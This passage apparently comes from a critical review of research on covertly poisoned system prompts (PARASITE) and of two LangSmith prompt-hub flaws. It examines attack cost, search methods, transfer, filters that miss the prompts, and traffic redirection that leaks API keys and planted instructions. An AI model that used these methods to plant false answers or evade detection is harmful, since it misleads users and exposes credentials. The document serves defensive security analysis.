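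The estimate assumes short questions and short answers. A reasoning model would cost more because it writes at length before answering, and the customer normally pays for that text. The estimate also seems to cover a single search, so an attacker would pay extra for searches that fail. If only one in four succeeded, the average cost of a success would be $8.

Even if the $2 search cost fifty times as much, the $100 would still be cheap compared with the fine-tuning that Pham and Le give as the alternative. In the first section's invented example, History Tutor misleads 50 people, so a $2 search costs four cents per person misled. The attacker's larger problem is getting people to adopt the prompt.

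Each search covers one target question. An attacker with five targets couldn't run five searches and combine the results, because the word changes that cause one error may interfere with another. Pham and Le's estimate does not cover attacks with multiple targets.

### Whether the search needs token probabilities

Pham and Le say that their method requires only the model's responses. But their loss uses cross-entropy, and computing that exactly requires the probability the model assigns to a given answer. They ran the open models on their own hardware, where all the probabilities can be read. Whether a commercial API returns the needed probabilities depends on the company.

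*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls black-box attacks "soft-label" when they use output probabilities and "hard-label" when they use only the final answer. The difference matters a lot when an attacker searches in small steps. Suppose the model gives the correct name with 99% probability, and the attacker tries two edits. One lowers the probability to 97% and the other to 60%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it outputs the correct name in all three cases, and the attacker can't see that the second edit came much closer to changing the answer. With probabilities, the attacker would see the cross-entropy of the correct answer rise from 0.01 to 0.03 with the first edit and to 0.51 with the second.

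An attacker who sees only text can still detect partial progress by testing several paraphrases of a question, since the model may fail on one before it fails on the others. He can also let the model answer with some randomness and repeat the question. If the correct answer has a 60% probability, about 8 answers in 20 would be wrong, though each test then takes 20 times as many queries. The rewriting stage needs probabilities less because its score uses F1, which the attacker can compute from text.

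APIs differ in what they return. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an OpenAI API that returned the probability of the most likely token and let customers bias the model towards tokens they chose. A customer could work out the probabilities of other tokens by adjusting that bias until a different token became the most likely. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude API returned only text, but that text-only searches still worked for other kinds of attack, with average query counts ranging from 5 to 450.

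Hiding token probabilities would therefore make the search slower and more expensive, but a company shouldn't count on it to prevent the attack.

### Other models and later versions

In *CAIN*, Pham and Le describe their attacks as transferable across model architectures. Their experiments tune the prompts separately for each model, which shows that the search method works on several models. But an attacker who publishes a prompt needs the finished text to work on whatever model the victim uses.

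The method depends partly on prompts transferring between models. Pham and Le describe a rewriting stage that scores its candidates on GPT-4o-mini, even if the attacker is targeting another model. The word changes then adapt the prompt to that target.

The closest evidence on finished prompts comes from benign prompts that researchers tuned for accuracy on one model and then ran on another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) did this with chess puzzles in 49 pairings of models. Average accuracy rose in 31 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt tuned on a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for five reasoning tasks on DeepSeek-V3 and moved them to Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the starting prompts, but generally by less than on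 DeepSeek-V3, and a few did worse.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped tuned system prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Most swaps made no difference or did harm, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. The receiving model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the items.

A covert poisoned prompt would probably transfer less well than these did, because it exploits a weakness specific to one model, whereas a good chess prompt can contain advice that helps any model. The 90.4% figure suggests that on a model the prompt wasn't written for, most answers would stay the same, probably including the correct one about the election, leaving the victim with an ordinary tutor. A reviewer who tested the prompt on the wrong model would also find nothing, so a platform that tests uploads should run them on the model named in the listing. None of these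 studies tried a poisoned prompt on a second model, so all of this is inference.

An update to the same product can cause similar trouble. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates failed to transfer even within one model family. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) treats moving from an older model to a newer one, such as GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, as a new tuning job that starts from the old prompt. An attacker could retune History Tutor the same way and upload the new version, but copies people had already saved would keep the old text.

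Even a downloaded open model can vary between users. Pham and Le ran theirs in a compressed 8-bit format, and a victim might run the same model at full precision. The difference is small, but it could matter if the false answer was only slightly more probable than the correct one.

### Whether the API provider could notice

Pham and Le do not discuss whether the API provider could detect a search. The provider would see thousands of calls that place nearly the same system prompt before the same few dozen questions, but developers who tune honest prompts produce much the same pattern. Each request also looks innocent by itself, since it contains a general-knowledge question and an instruction to answer it.

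Unlike a prompt repository, the provider receives the target question, so it could notice that a customer keeps sending the same question in 11 wordings and keeps the prompt edits that make the model worse at answering it. An honest developer would normally discard those edits. This pattern might be enough to detect attackers, but the provider would have to distinguish them from people who test models for weaknesses, who also look for prompts that cause errors. It is unclear whether any provider looks for this pattern.

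Such monitoring could not cover open models, because an attacker can make all the word changes on his own computer, as Pham and Le did for theirs. If he used GPT-4o-mini for the rewriting stage, that stage would still send requests to OpenAI, but three rounds of 31 questions require only 93 scoring calls, plus a few for analysis and rewriting.

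## What the PARASITE experiments found

Pham and Le first posted their paper in May 2025 as *CAIN*, then renamed it *SPECTRE*, and published it as *PARASITE* in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading peer-reviewed conference on language technology. The *CAIN* abstract reported a fall of up to 40% in F1 on target questions. In the *PARASITE* abstract, Pham and Le claim a fall of up to 70% "with minimal degradation to general capabilities". Two small open models did lose more than 70 points on target questions, but the claim of minimal degradation holds for only one of the eight models below.

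### How they tested the finished prompts

The untargeted experiment, in which any wrong answer counted as a success, used TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. For each open model, Pham and Le picked 100 questions that the model answered correctly under a "manual" prompt, a short instruction to answer general-knowledge questions without explanation. They ran a separate search for each question, using 10 paraphrases of it and 20 benign questions.

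They then tested each finished prompt on new paraphrases and on 1,000 new benign questions. A search that keeps repeating the same 31 questions could find a prompt that works only on those, so the fresh questions are an important part of the design. (The paper is inconsistent about how many new paraphrases each target question had. It gives 100 in one place and 10 in another.)

Half of the benign questions were ones the model originally got wrong. The manual prompt should therefore score close to 100 on the target questions and somewhere around 50 on the benign ones, and a perfect attack would take the target score to zero without moving the benign score. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

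| Model | Target, manual prompt | Target, poisoned prompt | Benign, no system prompt | Benign, manual prompt | Benign, poisoned prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 54.00 | 33.36 | 66.48 | 73.09 | 63.84 |
| Llama2-13B | 96.50 | 32.66 | 76.29 | 85.00 | 66.77 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 99.75 | 27.46 | 58.59 | 64.25 | 45.15 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.00 | 28.15 | 56.42 | 52.11 | 43.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.47 | 34.94 | 70.33 | 56.74 | 50.31 |
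| Pythia-12B | 100.00 | 32.32 | 40.98 | 54.82 | 49.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.28 | 52.44 | not given | 68.22 | 71.44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.55 | 69.47 | not given | 69.15 | 61.00 |

### The damage to target questions

On five of the six open models, the poisoned prompts cut the target score by at least 60 points. A small part of this drop comes from the choice of questions, because a model that answers 100 questions correctly under one prompt will miss a few under almost any other. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, fell from 95.47 to 82.12 with no system prompt. Subtracting that drop of about 13 points from 60 still leaves about 47 points due to the attack.

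The wrong answers varied with the wording of the question. Asked which journalist first reported the My Lai massacre, a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B named David Isenberg instead of Seymour Hersh. When the question was reworded four times, it named Hersh once, David Halberstam twice and the New York Times once. Such inconsistency would suit an attacker who only wants to cause confusion, but a student who asked History Tutor twice might notice that the answer had changed.

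Two baselines in the table look wrong. Llama2-7B was supposed to have answered all of its target questions correctly under the manual prompt, but it scored only 54 on them. Llama2-13B scored 85 on benign questions, although half of them were supposed to be questions it got wrong. Both Llama 2 results therefore deserve less weight than the others.

### Whether the degradation was minimal

GPT-4o-mini's benign score rose by about three points under the poisoned prompts, while the other seven models lost between 6 and 19 points. The two reductions above 70 points came from DeepSeek-7B, which lost 8 of its 52 benign points (about 16%), and Llama3.1-8B, which lost nearly 30% of its benign score.

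The damage looks larger under exact match, a stricter score that gives no credit for partial overlap. DeepSeek-7B's exact-match score on benign questions fell from 49.80 to 31.75, so at least 36% of the answers that had matched exactly no longer did. Some of the new answers were probably correct but wordier. In one published example, the poisoned model answers a question about Christian Doppler's nationality with a whole sentence about his life, although it also wrongly calls him German instead of Austrian.

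On five of the six open models, the poisoned prompts gave worse answers to benign questions than no system prompt. This could hurt an attack that needs good reviews, since people usually download a prompt to get better answers. A user could check for the problem by asking the same questions with and without the prompt, but the check needs many questions. Llama2-13B's exact-match score was 67.70 with no prompt and 57.14 with the poisoned ones, a gap of only about one and a half standard errors with 100 questions per run.

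An honest author who stopped after the rewriting stage would have had prompts that improved GPT-4o-mini's performance on benign questions more than the malicious ones did. The rewritten prompts scored 76.66, and the word changes that caused the false answers then lowered the score by about five points.

Pham and Le summarise each attack by subtracting the target score from the benign score, so a larger gap means a stronger attack. The gap is a poor way to compare models because it depends heavily on their starting scores. On Llama2-7B, the unpoisoned manual prompt has a gap of 19.09, which is larger than the gap for the poisoned prompts on six of the other seven models.

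Some of the reference answers are also poor. One benign question asks for the American venue of the Live Aid concert. The model correctly answers "John F. Kennedy Stadium", but the reference answer is "Philadelphia", which shares no words with it. Another asks which hymn closes the Last Night of the Proms, and the reference answer is "Neighbourhoods of Jerusalem", apparently the title of the wrong encyclopedia article. Bad references affect the honest and poisoned prompts alike, so they don't explain the large drops on target questions, but they make the benign scores only a rough guide to how often the models were right.

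### Ten questions per commercial model

To save money, Pham and Le used only 10 target questions for each of the two OpenAI models. The word changes caused nearly all of the drop in these models' scores. GPT-4o-mini still scored 94.48 on the target questions with the rewritten prompts, but fell to 52.44 after the search altered individual words. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 96.57 to 69.47.

An average of 52 over 10 questions could mean that the prompts worked every time on about half of the questions and never on the rest, or that they worked about half the time on every question. In the first case, the standard error is about 16 points. The experiment shows that the attack can work on a commercial model, but it can't establish how often. It also can't show that GPT-4o-mini is more vulnerable than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the 17-point difference between them could be due to chance.

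The all-or-nothing case would be better for an attacker. He needs only one prompt that works on one question, and he can test prompts before uploading and discard the failures. If he has some freedom to choose the question, an average over all the target questions may therefore understate how effective a prompt he could publish.

### Forcing a particular false answer

The targeted experiment is closer to the History Tutor story. Pham and Le took 239 questions from six categories of TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and searched for prompts that made a model choose the false answer from two options. They then tested the finished prompts on that format and on four-option and free-form answers, which the search had not used.

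In one example, the question is why Russia is a member of the EU, and one answer option is that it isn't a member. DeepSeek-7B chose that option under the rewritten prompt but chose the false one after the word-level changes to the prompt.

A high score on target questions now means that the attack worked. The table gives the target F1 at each stage:

| Model and format | No system prompt | Manual prompt | Rewritten prompt | After word changes |
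| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-7B, two options | 39.38 | 34.67 | 49.66 | 58.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B, four options | 25.13 | 34.85 | 35.45 | 43.92 |
| DeepSeek-7B, free-form | 47.55 | 0.18 | 51.36 | 56.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two options | 51.33 | 41.52 | 36.34 | 73.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four options | 54.06 | 44.94 | 36.55 | 70.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, free-form | 48.15 | 58.55 | 55.94 | 62.18 |

The models often chose the false answer even without an attack, which is unsurprising for small models facing questions designed to mislead. On two-option questions, the finished prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 22 points over no system prompt and 32 over the manual prompt. In the formula for the number of people misled, *s* should include only the increase over no system prompt, since the model would have made the other errors anyway.

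On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack carried over well from two options to four, but the free-form result was much weaker. The model scored 62.18, less than four points above its score under the honest manual prompt. Its benign score in the same test was 41.55, compared with 52.89 with no system prompt. Pham and Le nevertheless describe "remarkable transferability" between formats and argue that the prompts change how the model reasons about the answer.

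Free-form scoring counts some vague or irrelevant replies as the false answer, because a program matches every reply to the listed option closest in meaning. DeepSeek-7B's 0.18 under the manual prompt looks like a fault in the test, because its benign score there was also only 1.00. Better evidence would help most in this format, since most people talk to a tutor in free-form text.

The benign questions in the targeted experiment also covered a narrower range than the trivia test. Each question had 50 paraphrases, but there were only five questions per category, or 30 different questions if all six categories contributed. A prompt could preserve accuracy on those 30 and still damage answers on many other subjects.

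### Missing baselines and repeated figures

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the target score was 84.44 with two options, 78.33 with four and 84.00 in free-form text. On GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 45.00, 60.50 and 52.50. The paper gives no score for either model under an honest prompt, which makes GPT-4o-mini's two-option score of 45.00 very hard to interpret. Random guessing would score about 50. The attack was a considerable success if GPT-4o-mini would normally choose the false answer 10% of the time, but it had almost no effect if the normal rate is 40%.

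The benign scores give a rough baseline for judging the attack. GPT-4o-mini scored 78.46 on the two-option benign questions, so it got around one in five wrong. If the target questions were about as hard, the attack roughly doubled its error rate. By the same comparison, the attack looks strong on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also got about one in five benign questions wrong but chose the attacker's answer on more than four in five target questions. However, the benign and target questions were different, and there were only ten targets per model.

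Another table in the April 2026 preprint largely repeats these results for commercial models under other model names. Different models are unlikely to produce the same figures, so this is probably a copying error, and it leaves some doubt about which models the figures belong to.

Smaller errors appear elsewhere. For ECLIPSE, a jailbreaking method that Pham and Le adapted as a comparison, the table gives a gap of −30.02 between benign and target scores on both Llama3.1 and Pythia. The correct gaps are 3.06 and −0.96, and −30.02 is the figure for Llama3.1 with no system prompt. DeepSeek-7B's combined free-form score is listed as 55.28, but its two parts average 50.78. None of these mistakes reverses a main result, but it is best to recalculate any particular number from the underlying scores before using it.

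### Which parts of the method matter

Pham and Le also tried skipping the rewriting stage and changing words directly in the manual prompt. They report that the full method consistently did better, but in the untargeted experiment it was clearly better on only three of six models. The biggest difference was on Qwen2.5-7B, where the gap was 15.37 with the full method and −14.42 with word changes alone. The two versions were nearly equal on Llama2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and skipping the rewriting worked better on Llama2-13B, with a gap of 40.48 instead of 34.11.

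In the targeted experiment, the rewriting helped on both models tested. This may be because producing a particular wrong answer requires a better starting point than producing any wrong answer, which almost any disturbance can do.

The attacker can also set the search to require that a prompt corrupt more of the 11 wordings of the target question. When Pham and Le did this on DeepSeek-7B, the target score in the untargeted attack fell from about 40 to about 10, with a modest loss on benign questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, the targeted score rose from about 50 to over 80 when a prompt had to corrupt at least eight wordings. The method can therefore produce stronger attacks than the main results show. However, adding more benign questions to the search did not reduce the damage to performance on benign questions for Llama2-13B.

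The attack worked on Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models often answered benign questions better while under attack. Pham and Le suggest that larger models are better at following the legitimate instructions in the prompt. That would help the attacker, because the prompt would look more reliable to someone testing it. But all of these models belong to one family, and even the largest is small compared with current commercial models.

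### Four filters that missed the prompts

The defence tests began with four automatic filters: GPT-5 acting as a judge, GPT-5 checking grammar, Meta's Llama Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. Each caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts. GPT-5 caught about 81% of ECLIPSE's prompts, which are mostly gibberish.

Two of these results provide little information about the attack. Llama Guard and the Azure service look for harmful content such as violence or hate, and a slightly garbled request to answer trivia questions contains none. A platform that relied on them would miss the attack because they are built to detect something else.

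The low detection rate for the grammar check is more surprising, because the published examples are full of errors. One tells the model to "salary exceptional attention to details", which a human reader would probably find strange, and another asks for "your chosen solvent" where it means the chosen answer. The nine excerpts from genuine system prompts that Pham and Le collected also contain mistakes, but only ordinary ones such as "soley" and "a idea", with no nonsensical synonyms. A platform therefore can't reject every prompt with a typo, but the excerpts don't show how many honest prompts a filter for nonsensical word choices would reject.

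Pham and Le also say that perplexity filters are ineffective, but they don't include one among the four filters they compare. They point out that the prompts have very little in common with the target questions (cosine similarity below 0.05). This explains why a search for the target's subject would fail, but it is irrelevant to perplexity, which misspellings and odd synonyms should raise. Natural errors in honest prompts would make a perplexity threshold harder to set, but how much harder would have to be measured.

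### Typos that seem both essential and unimportant

The search introduces typos (small spelling and spacing errors) and replaces words with synonyms. When Pham and Le barred the search from using typos, the attack became much less effective on Qwen2.5-7B, with the target score falling from 67.9 to 22.7 and the benign score from 62.8 to 22.6. They conclude that typos give the search many small steps to choose from, and that it gets stuck without them.

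Pham and Le then tested a defence in which GPT-4o-mini corrects the errors in a finished prompt. On two-option questions, DeepSeek-7B's target score fell only from 58.92 to 55.81. They infer that the attack works through deeper meaning rather than surface typos.

Both findings could be true. Typos might help the search reach a good prompt without being necessary in the final text. The two results also come from different models, and correction leaves some of the synonym changes in place. In one published example, the phrase "multiple-choice interview" remains after correction.

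But the stage-by-stage scores suggest a simpler reading of the DeepSeek result. The rewritten prompts already scored 49.66 with no deliberate typos. Word changes raised this by about nine points, and correction then removed about three of the nine, so most of the remaining score was there before the search added any typos. Correction also brings a prompt close to its rewritten version again, so it is unsurprising that the two perform similarly.

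The collapse on Qwen2.5-7B is harder to accept as described. The 67.9 is the average of the benign and target scores, not the target score itself, which was 73.03. More importantly, a search that gets stuck should return something close to its starting point, and the rewritten prompts scored 66.24 on benign questions. The score instead fell to 22.6, far below chance on questions with two options. This looks more like damage to the instruction about how to answer, which synonym changes could easily cause. If so, the experiment shows that synonyms alone can break a prompt, and it is weaker evidence that the attack needs typos.

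In free-form text, correction disrupted the attack but also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's benign score from 41.55 to 21.7. Pham and Le treat this drop as a trade-off of the defence. Yet the rewritten prompts, which were already clean, scored 46.68 on the same test, so it isn't clear why fixing the spelling would lower the score so much. The prompts tell the model to choose among options, which free-form questions don't have, and this mismatch may make all of these scores unstable.

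A correction pass would be easy for a platform to run, but it would not be enough. On two-option questions, the corrected prompts still made DeepSeek-7B give the false answer more often than the manual prompt did (55.81 against 34.67).

Another possible defence is to reword the user's question before the model sees it, in case the attack depends on exact phrasing. Pham and Le reject this, saying that their prompts also worked on new paraphrases, with target scores above 60. Qwen2.5-7B scored above 60 in all three formats, but DeepSeek-7B did not reach 60 in any of them, although its scores did rise on new wordings.

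### Conditions the experiments did not cover

The experiments used neutral factual questions, and only 10 of the 239 questions in the targeted experiment were about politics. A question such as whom to vote for has no correct answer, so F1 and exact match could not measure success in the same way. An attacker might also have to overcome a commercial model's special training to avoid recommending a candidate.

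Pham and Le acknowledge that their experiments did not include human readers or longer conversations, that they tested only English, and that benchmark questions may not represent what people really ask. They also did not start the search from known jailbreaks, which they expect would speed it up but make the prompts more conspicuous.

Another limit is that the prompts are short. The rewriting stage calls for 50 to 100 words, and the published examples only tell the model to answer general-knowledge questions accurately. A real History Tutor would need far more detailed instructions, and a misspelled word might have much less influence in a prompt ten times as long. On small open models, longer prompts weakened even Zhang and colleagues' explicit "cf" rule, and a covert attack's prompt contains no explicit rule for the model to follow.

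Because the tables contain errors, independent confirmation would help. Promptfoo catalogues the paper under its earlier title, *SPECTRE*, and attributes the findings to it without claiming to have verified them. A useful replication would include an honest prompt as a baseline for every model and use far more than ten target questions on commercial models.

It would also need newer models. GPT-4o-mini came out two years before the ACL paper, and the experiments use GPT-5 only as a filter, not as a target, so the results may not hold for current models. A model that reasons at length before answering might recall the correct fact and recover from a strangely worded prompt. The reasoning models in *System Prompt Poisoning* did not recover, but that attack used explicit bad instructions or false examples, neither of which a PARASITE prompt contains.

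## Two security flaws in LangSmith's public prompt hub

A PARASITE prompt is only text, so it can harm its victim only through the model's answers. Some repositories also let an author publish settings with the text, and these settings can control where the victim's questions go before any model reads them. Security researchers have reported two flaws of this kind in LangChain's public prompt hub, one in 2024 and one in 2026, and LangChain has released fixes for both.

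### What a shared prompt can contain

The hub is part of LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building, testing and monitoring applications that use language models. LangSmith's customers include Microsoft and DHL, and Miggo Security's *Hack the AI Brain* reports that it handles nearly a billion events a day. That figure covers the whole platform, so it gives little idea of how many people use strangers' prompts.

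LangChain built the hub to make prompts easier to share and find. When it announced the LangSmith version in 2023, even people without LangSmith access could view, download and run the prompts. LangChain's *Public prompt hub*, a documentation page from 2025, warns that the prompts come from users and that LangChain does not review or endorse them. A user can run a prompt on the site, fork it (copy it into their own organisation's workspace) or fetch it with a program.

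An author can also save a prompt together with a model, as LangChain's *Manage prompts programmatically* explains. The saved settings can include the model's name and the web address that receives the requests. A company might change that address for legitimate reasons, such as to use a model it runs itself or to send all its traffic through an internal server that keeps records.

A request to a commercial model normally carries an API key, a secret string that works like a password and identifies the account to charge. Whoever controls the address the request is sent to receives the key as well as the question.

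### AgentSmith

Noma Security, an AI security company, found that an attacker could put his own server's address into a public hub entry, and named the flaw AgentSmith. According to The Hacker News, the weakness lay in Proxy Provider, a LangSmith feature that let people test a prompt on any model server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The attacker would build an agent (here, a prompt with its model settings), enter his server's address and share the agent on the hub.

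When a user who liked the description clicked "Try It" and typed a question, the question went to the attacker's server, along with the user's API key and any documents, images or voice recordings. The server could keep a copy, pass the request on to a real model and return the model's answer, so the agent would seem to work normally.

If the user then cloned the agent into a company workspace, the address came with it and the leak continued for as long as people used the agent. With the stolen OpenAI key, the attacker could use up the company's quota, run up its bill or access datasets it had uploaded to OpenAI. Cox (2025), in *60,000 Ways To Get AI Agents Wrong*, argues that losing the intercepted messages could be worse than losing the key, for example in health applications. That seems right for many users, since a company can replace a key in minutes but can't make a patient's records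 secret again.

The attacker could also change the model's answers. Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* mentions fraud and wrong automated decisions as possible results. *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses* (Alger, 2025) reports that Noma's team showed how a malicious proxy could impersonate a language model.

This would have been a much easier way to build History Tutor. The prompt itself could contain nothing malicious. The attacker's server would pass questions about Rome to a good model and return its answers unchanged, then substitute the wrong name whenever a student asked who won in 2020. He would not need to search for special wording, and he would lose no accuracy on benign questions. He would also see every question, so he would know how many people he had misled, and he could change the target at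 any time. He could even charge the correct answers to the victim's key.

The attacker would have to keep a server running, though, and an investigator could find its address in the agent's settings. A text-only prompt leaves no such address and keeps working after its author has disappeared.

### The fix and the search for victims

Noma reported the flaw to LangChain on October 29, 2024, and LangChain deployed a fix on November 6. The flaw became public in June 2025, when news reports rated it 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. BeyondMachines' *LangChain patches vulnerability called "AgentSmith" that exposed API Keys and user data* notes that the flaw has no CVE number, the identifier normally given to publicly catalogued flaws.

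Accounts of the fix differ slightly. The Hacker News describes a change to LangSmith's own servers plus a warning for anyone cloning an agent with a custom proxy. BeyondMachines describes only warnings, including a permanent banner on the agent's description page. Either way, a warning during cloning implies that people could still clone such agents, so the protection depended partly on users heeding it.

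In a statement quoted by BeyondMachines, LangChain said the flaw affected only people who chose to interact with malicious public prompts, "a small subset of our user base", and did not affect private agents or the core platform. LangChain gave no number there. According to Hackread, both Noma and LangChain found no evidence of active exploitation. If nobody published a malicious agent, nobody was affected, so "small subset" probably means the people who could have been affected because they used the public hub.

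The lack of evidence is some reason to think no attack took place, because LangChain stores the agents and their settings and could search them for unfamiliar server addresses, which no individual victim could do. But Hackread does not describe how the two companies searched, and an attacker might have deleted the malicious agent before they began. Victims were also unlikely to come forward, because a proxy that relayed their traffic normally would have given them no sign that anything was wrong.

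Alger quotes Thomas Richards of the software-security company Black Duck as saying that anyone who used a malicious proxy should replace their keys and check their logs. BeyondMachines tells readers they don't need to do anything because LangChain has already patched the flaw. Richards's advice is better for anyone who ran an unfamiliar agent before the fix, because the patch does not stop a stolen OpenAI key from working. Those users also may not have heard about the problem until June 2025, seven months after the fix.

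### CVE-2026-45134

AgentSmith affected people who tried out or cloned agents on LangSmith, while the flaw reported in 2026 affected programs that fetch prompts automatically through the LangSmith SDK, a software kit that developers build into their applications. GitHub's *GHSA-3644-Q5CJ-C5C7* (2026), a security advisory dated May 13, credits the user @Moaaz-0x with the first report. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE catalogue, rates its severity at 7.1.

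A developer fetches a prompt from her own organisation by giving the SDK its name. For a public prompt, she also gives the owner's name, in the form `owner/name`. The SDK downloads a manifest, a structured file that describes the prompt and anything saved with it, and deserialises it, building working software objects from the description. If the manifest describes a connection to a model at a certain address, the program can end up with that connection.

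Before the fix, the SDK treated a stranger's prompt the same way as a colleague's and gave no sign that the stranger's manifest came from outside the organisation. The settings worked as LangChain intended, and GitHub's advisory calls them supported features. The flaw was that nothing limited who could supply them.

According to the advisory, an application was exposed only if three things were true:

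- It fetched a public prompt by owner and name.
- An untrusted or compromised account had published or changed that prompt.
- It used the prompt without checking the contents independently.

The condition about accounts covers stolen accounts as well as anonymous ones. A respected teacher might publish an honest history prompt and later have her password stolen. An application that had used her prompt safely for a year could then receive the thief's version, even though the developer was right to trust her.

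### Redirected traffic, leaked keys and planted instructions

The most serious effect in the advisory is the one AgentSmith made possible, in which a manifest could point the application's model connection at an attacker's server. That server might then receive users' questions, the system prompt, documents the application had retrieved, and credentials. The attacker could also try to make the application send requests to addresses he could not reach himself, which is called server-side request forgery.

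The keys could leak even if the developer had been fairly careful. Developers usually keep keys in environment variables, which are stored outside the program's code. A manifest can refer to one of these secrets, and the SDK has an option, off by default, that fills in such references from the environment. But LangChain's *pull_prompt*, the reference page for the Python function that fetches prompts, warns that this option does not control every lookup. A model connection built from the manifest may look up the OpenAI key itself, because such connections normally do so when they start.

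So even with the secrets option off, a developer who fetched a prompt whose model settings contained an attacker's address could send the attacker her key with her first question. The manifest would not need to mention the key. LangChain's instructions make this more likely because they tell developers who fetch a prompt with its model to set the right environment variables.

Another option, include_model, loads the saved model along with the prompt and is also off by default. Turning it on lets a manifest create more kinds of object, including connections to other companies' models, which the advisory says materially increases the risk. The advisory does not specify which of the effects require this option. It does not list running arbitrary code among the realistic effects, so the flaw was less dangerous than some others involving deserialisation of untrusted data.

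The advisory also lists system messages written by the attacker, which need no hostile address or stolen key. A manifest could contain a plainly worded rule like those Zhang and colleagues tested.

This effect adds little to the severity score. CVSS rates damage to confidentiality (secrets getting out), integrity (an attacker changing data) and availability (the system going down). MITRE's record lists high damage to confidentiality, low damage to integrity and none to availability. Changing only the confidentiality rating to none lowers the score from 7.1 to 4.3, which is "medium". If integrity were also raised to high, the score would still be only 6.5. A company that prioritizes fixes by severity score would therefore rank a prompt that only gives false answers well below one that leaks keys, although the false answers could matter more to a school.

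### How serious it was in practice

There is no sign that anyone used this flaw to attack real users either. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in its assessment of June 2, 2026, which is included in MITRE's record. It also judged that attackers could not automate the attack and that its technical impact was partial. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), an entry in the software company's bug tracker, rates the flaw medium, while GitHub's advisory rates it high.

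The lower rating is defensible because an attacker has to wait for a developer to choose the malicious prompt, which also limits the text-only attack. But a single developer who chooses it exposes everyone who uses that developer's application.

CISA's "none" means the agency knew of no attack, but a quiet one might have escaped notice. CISA made the assessment less than three weeks after the advisory, and a redirected application could keep answering normally, as an AgentSmith victim's agent would have.

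### Blocking public prompts by default

LangChain's fix makes the SDK refuse to fetch a public prompt by owner and name unless the developer adds a setting called `dangerously_pull_public_prompt` to her code (the JavaScript version has an equivalent). The name is well designed because the developer sees the warning when she decides to fetch the prompt, and a colleague who reviews the code later will see it too.

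LangChain added the block in version 0.8.0 of the Python SDK and version 0.6.0 of the JavaScript SDK. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2582* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists every earlier Python release as affected. GitHub also lists two other LangChain packages for Python that need updates, so upgrading the SDK alone may not be enough. Applications stay exposed until their developers upgrade them, because LangChain can't apply this fix from its own side as it did for AgentSmith.

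The block also makes it harder to load a stranger's settings by accident. Previously, a developer could do so by copying a line of code from a tutorial, without realising that she had made a choice about security. Now that line fails unless she adds a setting with "dangerously" in its name. Some developers will no doubt add it just to make the error go away, but they will at least have seen that warning.

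### Prompts as executable configuration

The advisory recommends that developers treat a prompt as "executable configuration" instead of plain text. Configuration means settings that people can change without rewriting a program's code, such as the address of a database. It is executable, in the advisory's sense, when loading it makes the program build objects and connect to places that the prompt's author chose. The advisory therefore recommends that organisations review and audit prompts as they would application code.

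With AgentSmith, the victim saw a description of a helpful agent, but the agent's settings contained a harmful address. With the SDK, a developer who requested a prompt could also receive a model connection. In both cases, the worst losses, the keys and private messages, came from settings bundled with the prompt text, so someone who read the whole prompt would have found nothing wrong.

The settings are easier to check than the text, however. A program can reject any address in a manifest that the company does not recognise, or the company can block its applications from contacting unknown servers. There is no comparable list of safe sentences to check the text against. The simplest protection against bad settings is for users to copy only the text of a prompt and choose the model and its address themselves. This would have stopped the redirection in both cases, but it would not protect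 against malicious text like that in the poisoned History Tutor.

LangChain still offers the public hub, but its current documentation also describes "contexts", versioned bundles of instructions and tools that can define a whole agent. Because these packages are larger than prompts, reading only their prose reveals less of what they contain.

### What the opt-in leaves unsolved

The opt-in setting lets a developer fetch a prompt but doesn't help her judge whether it is safe. LangChain tells her to review the contents rather than just trust the account that published them. This works for a strange server address or an explicit rule about an election, but a covert prompt could pass even a careful review.

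If she asks for the latest version, the prompt's author can also change it after she has reviewed it. Recent versions of the SDK keep fetched prompts in memory and by default refresh them in the background, so a running application could pick up the new text without a restart. An attacker could publish a harmless History Tutor, wait for developers to test and adopt it, and add the false answer later. The attacker could also send out retuned versions of a covert prompt this way, though they would never reach saved copies.

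LangChain recommends requesting a specific saved version, called a commit, instead of the latest. This prevents silent changes, but users also miss the author's legitimate improvements until someone reviews the next version.

The SDK does not require the opt-in for prompts stored in the developer's own organisation, including forks of public prompts. If a colleague forks History Tutor into the company's workspace, the developer can apparently fetch it by name alone, with no warning, even though a stranger wrote it. The banner and cloning warning that LangChain added after AgentSmith might alert the colleague to a custom proxy, but they would not flag a false rule in the prompt's text.

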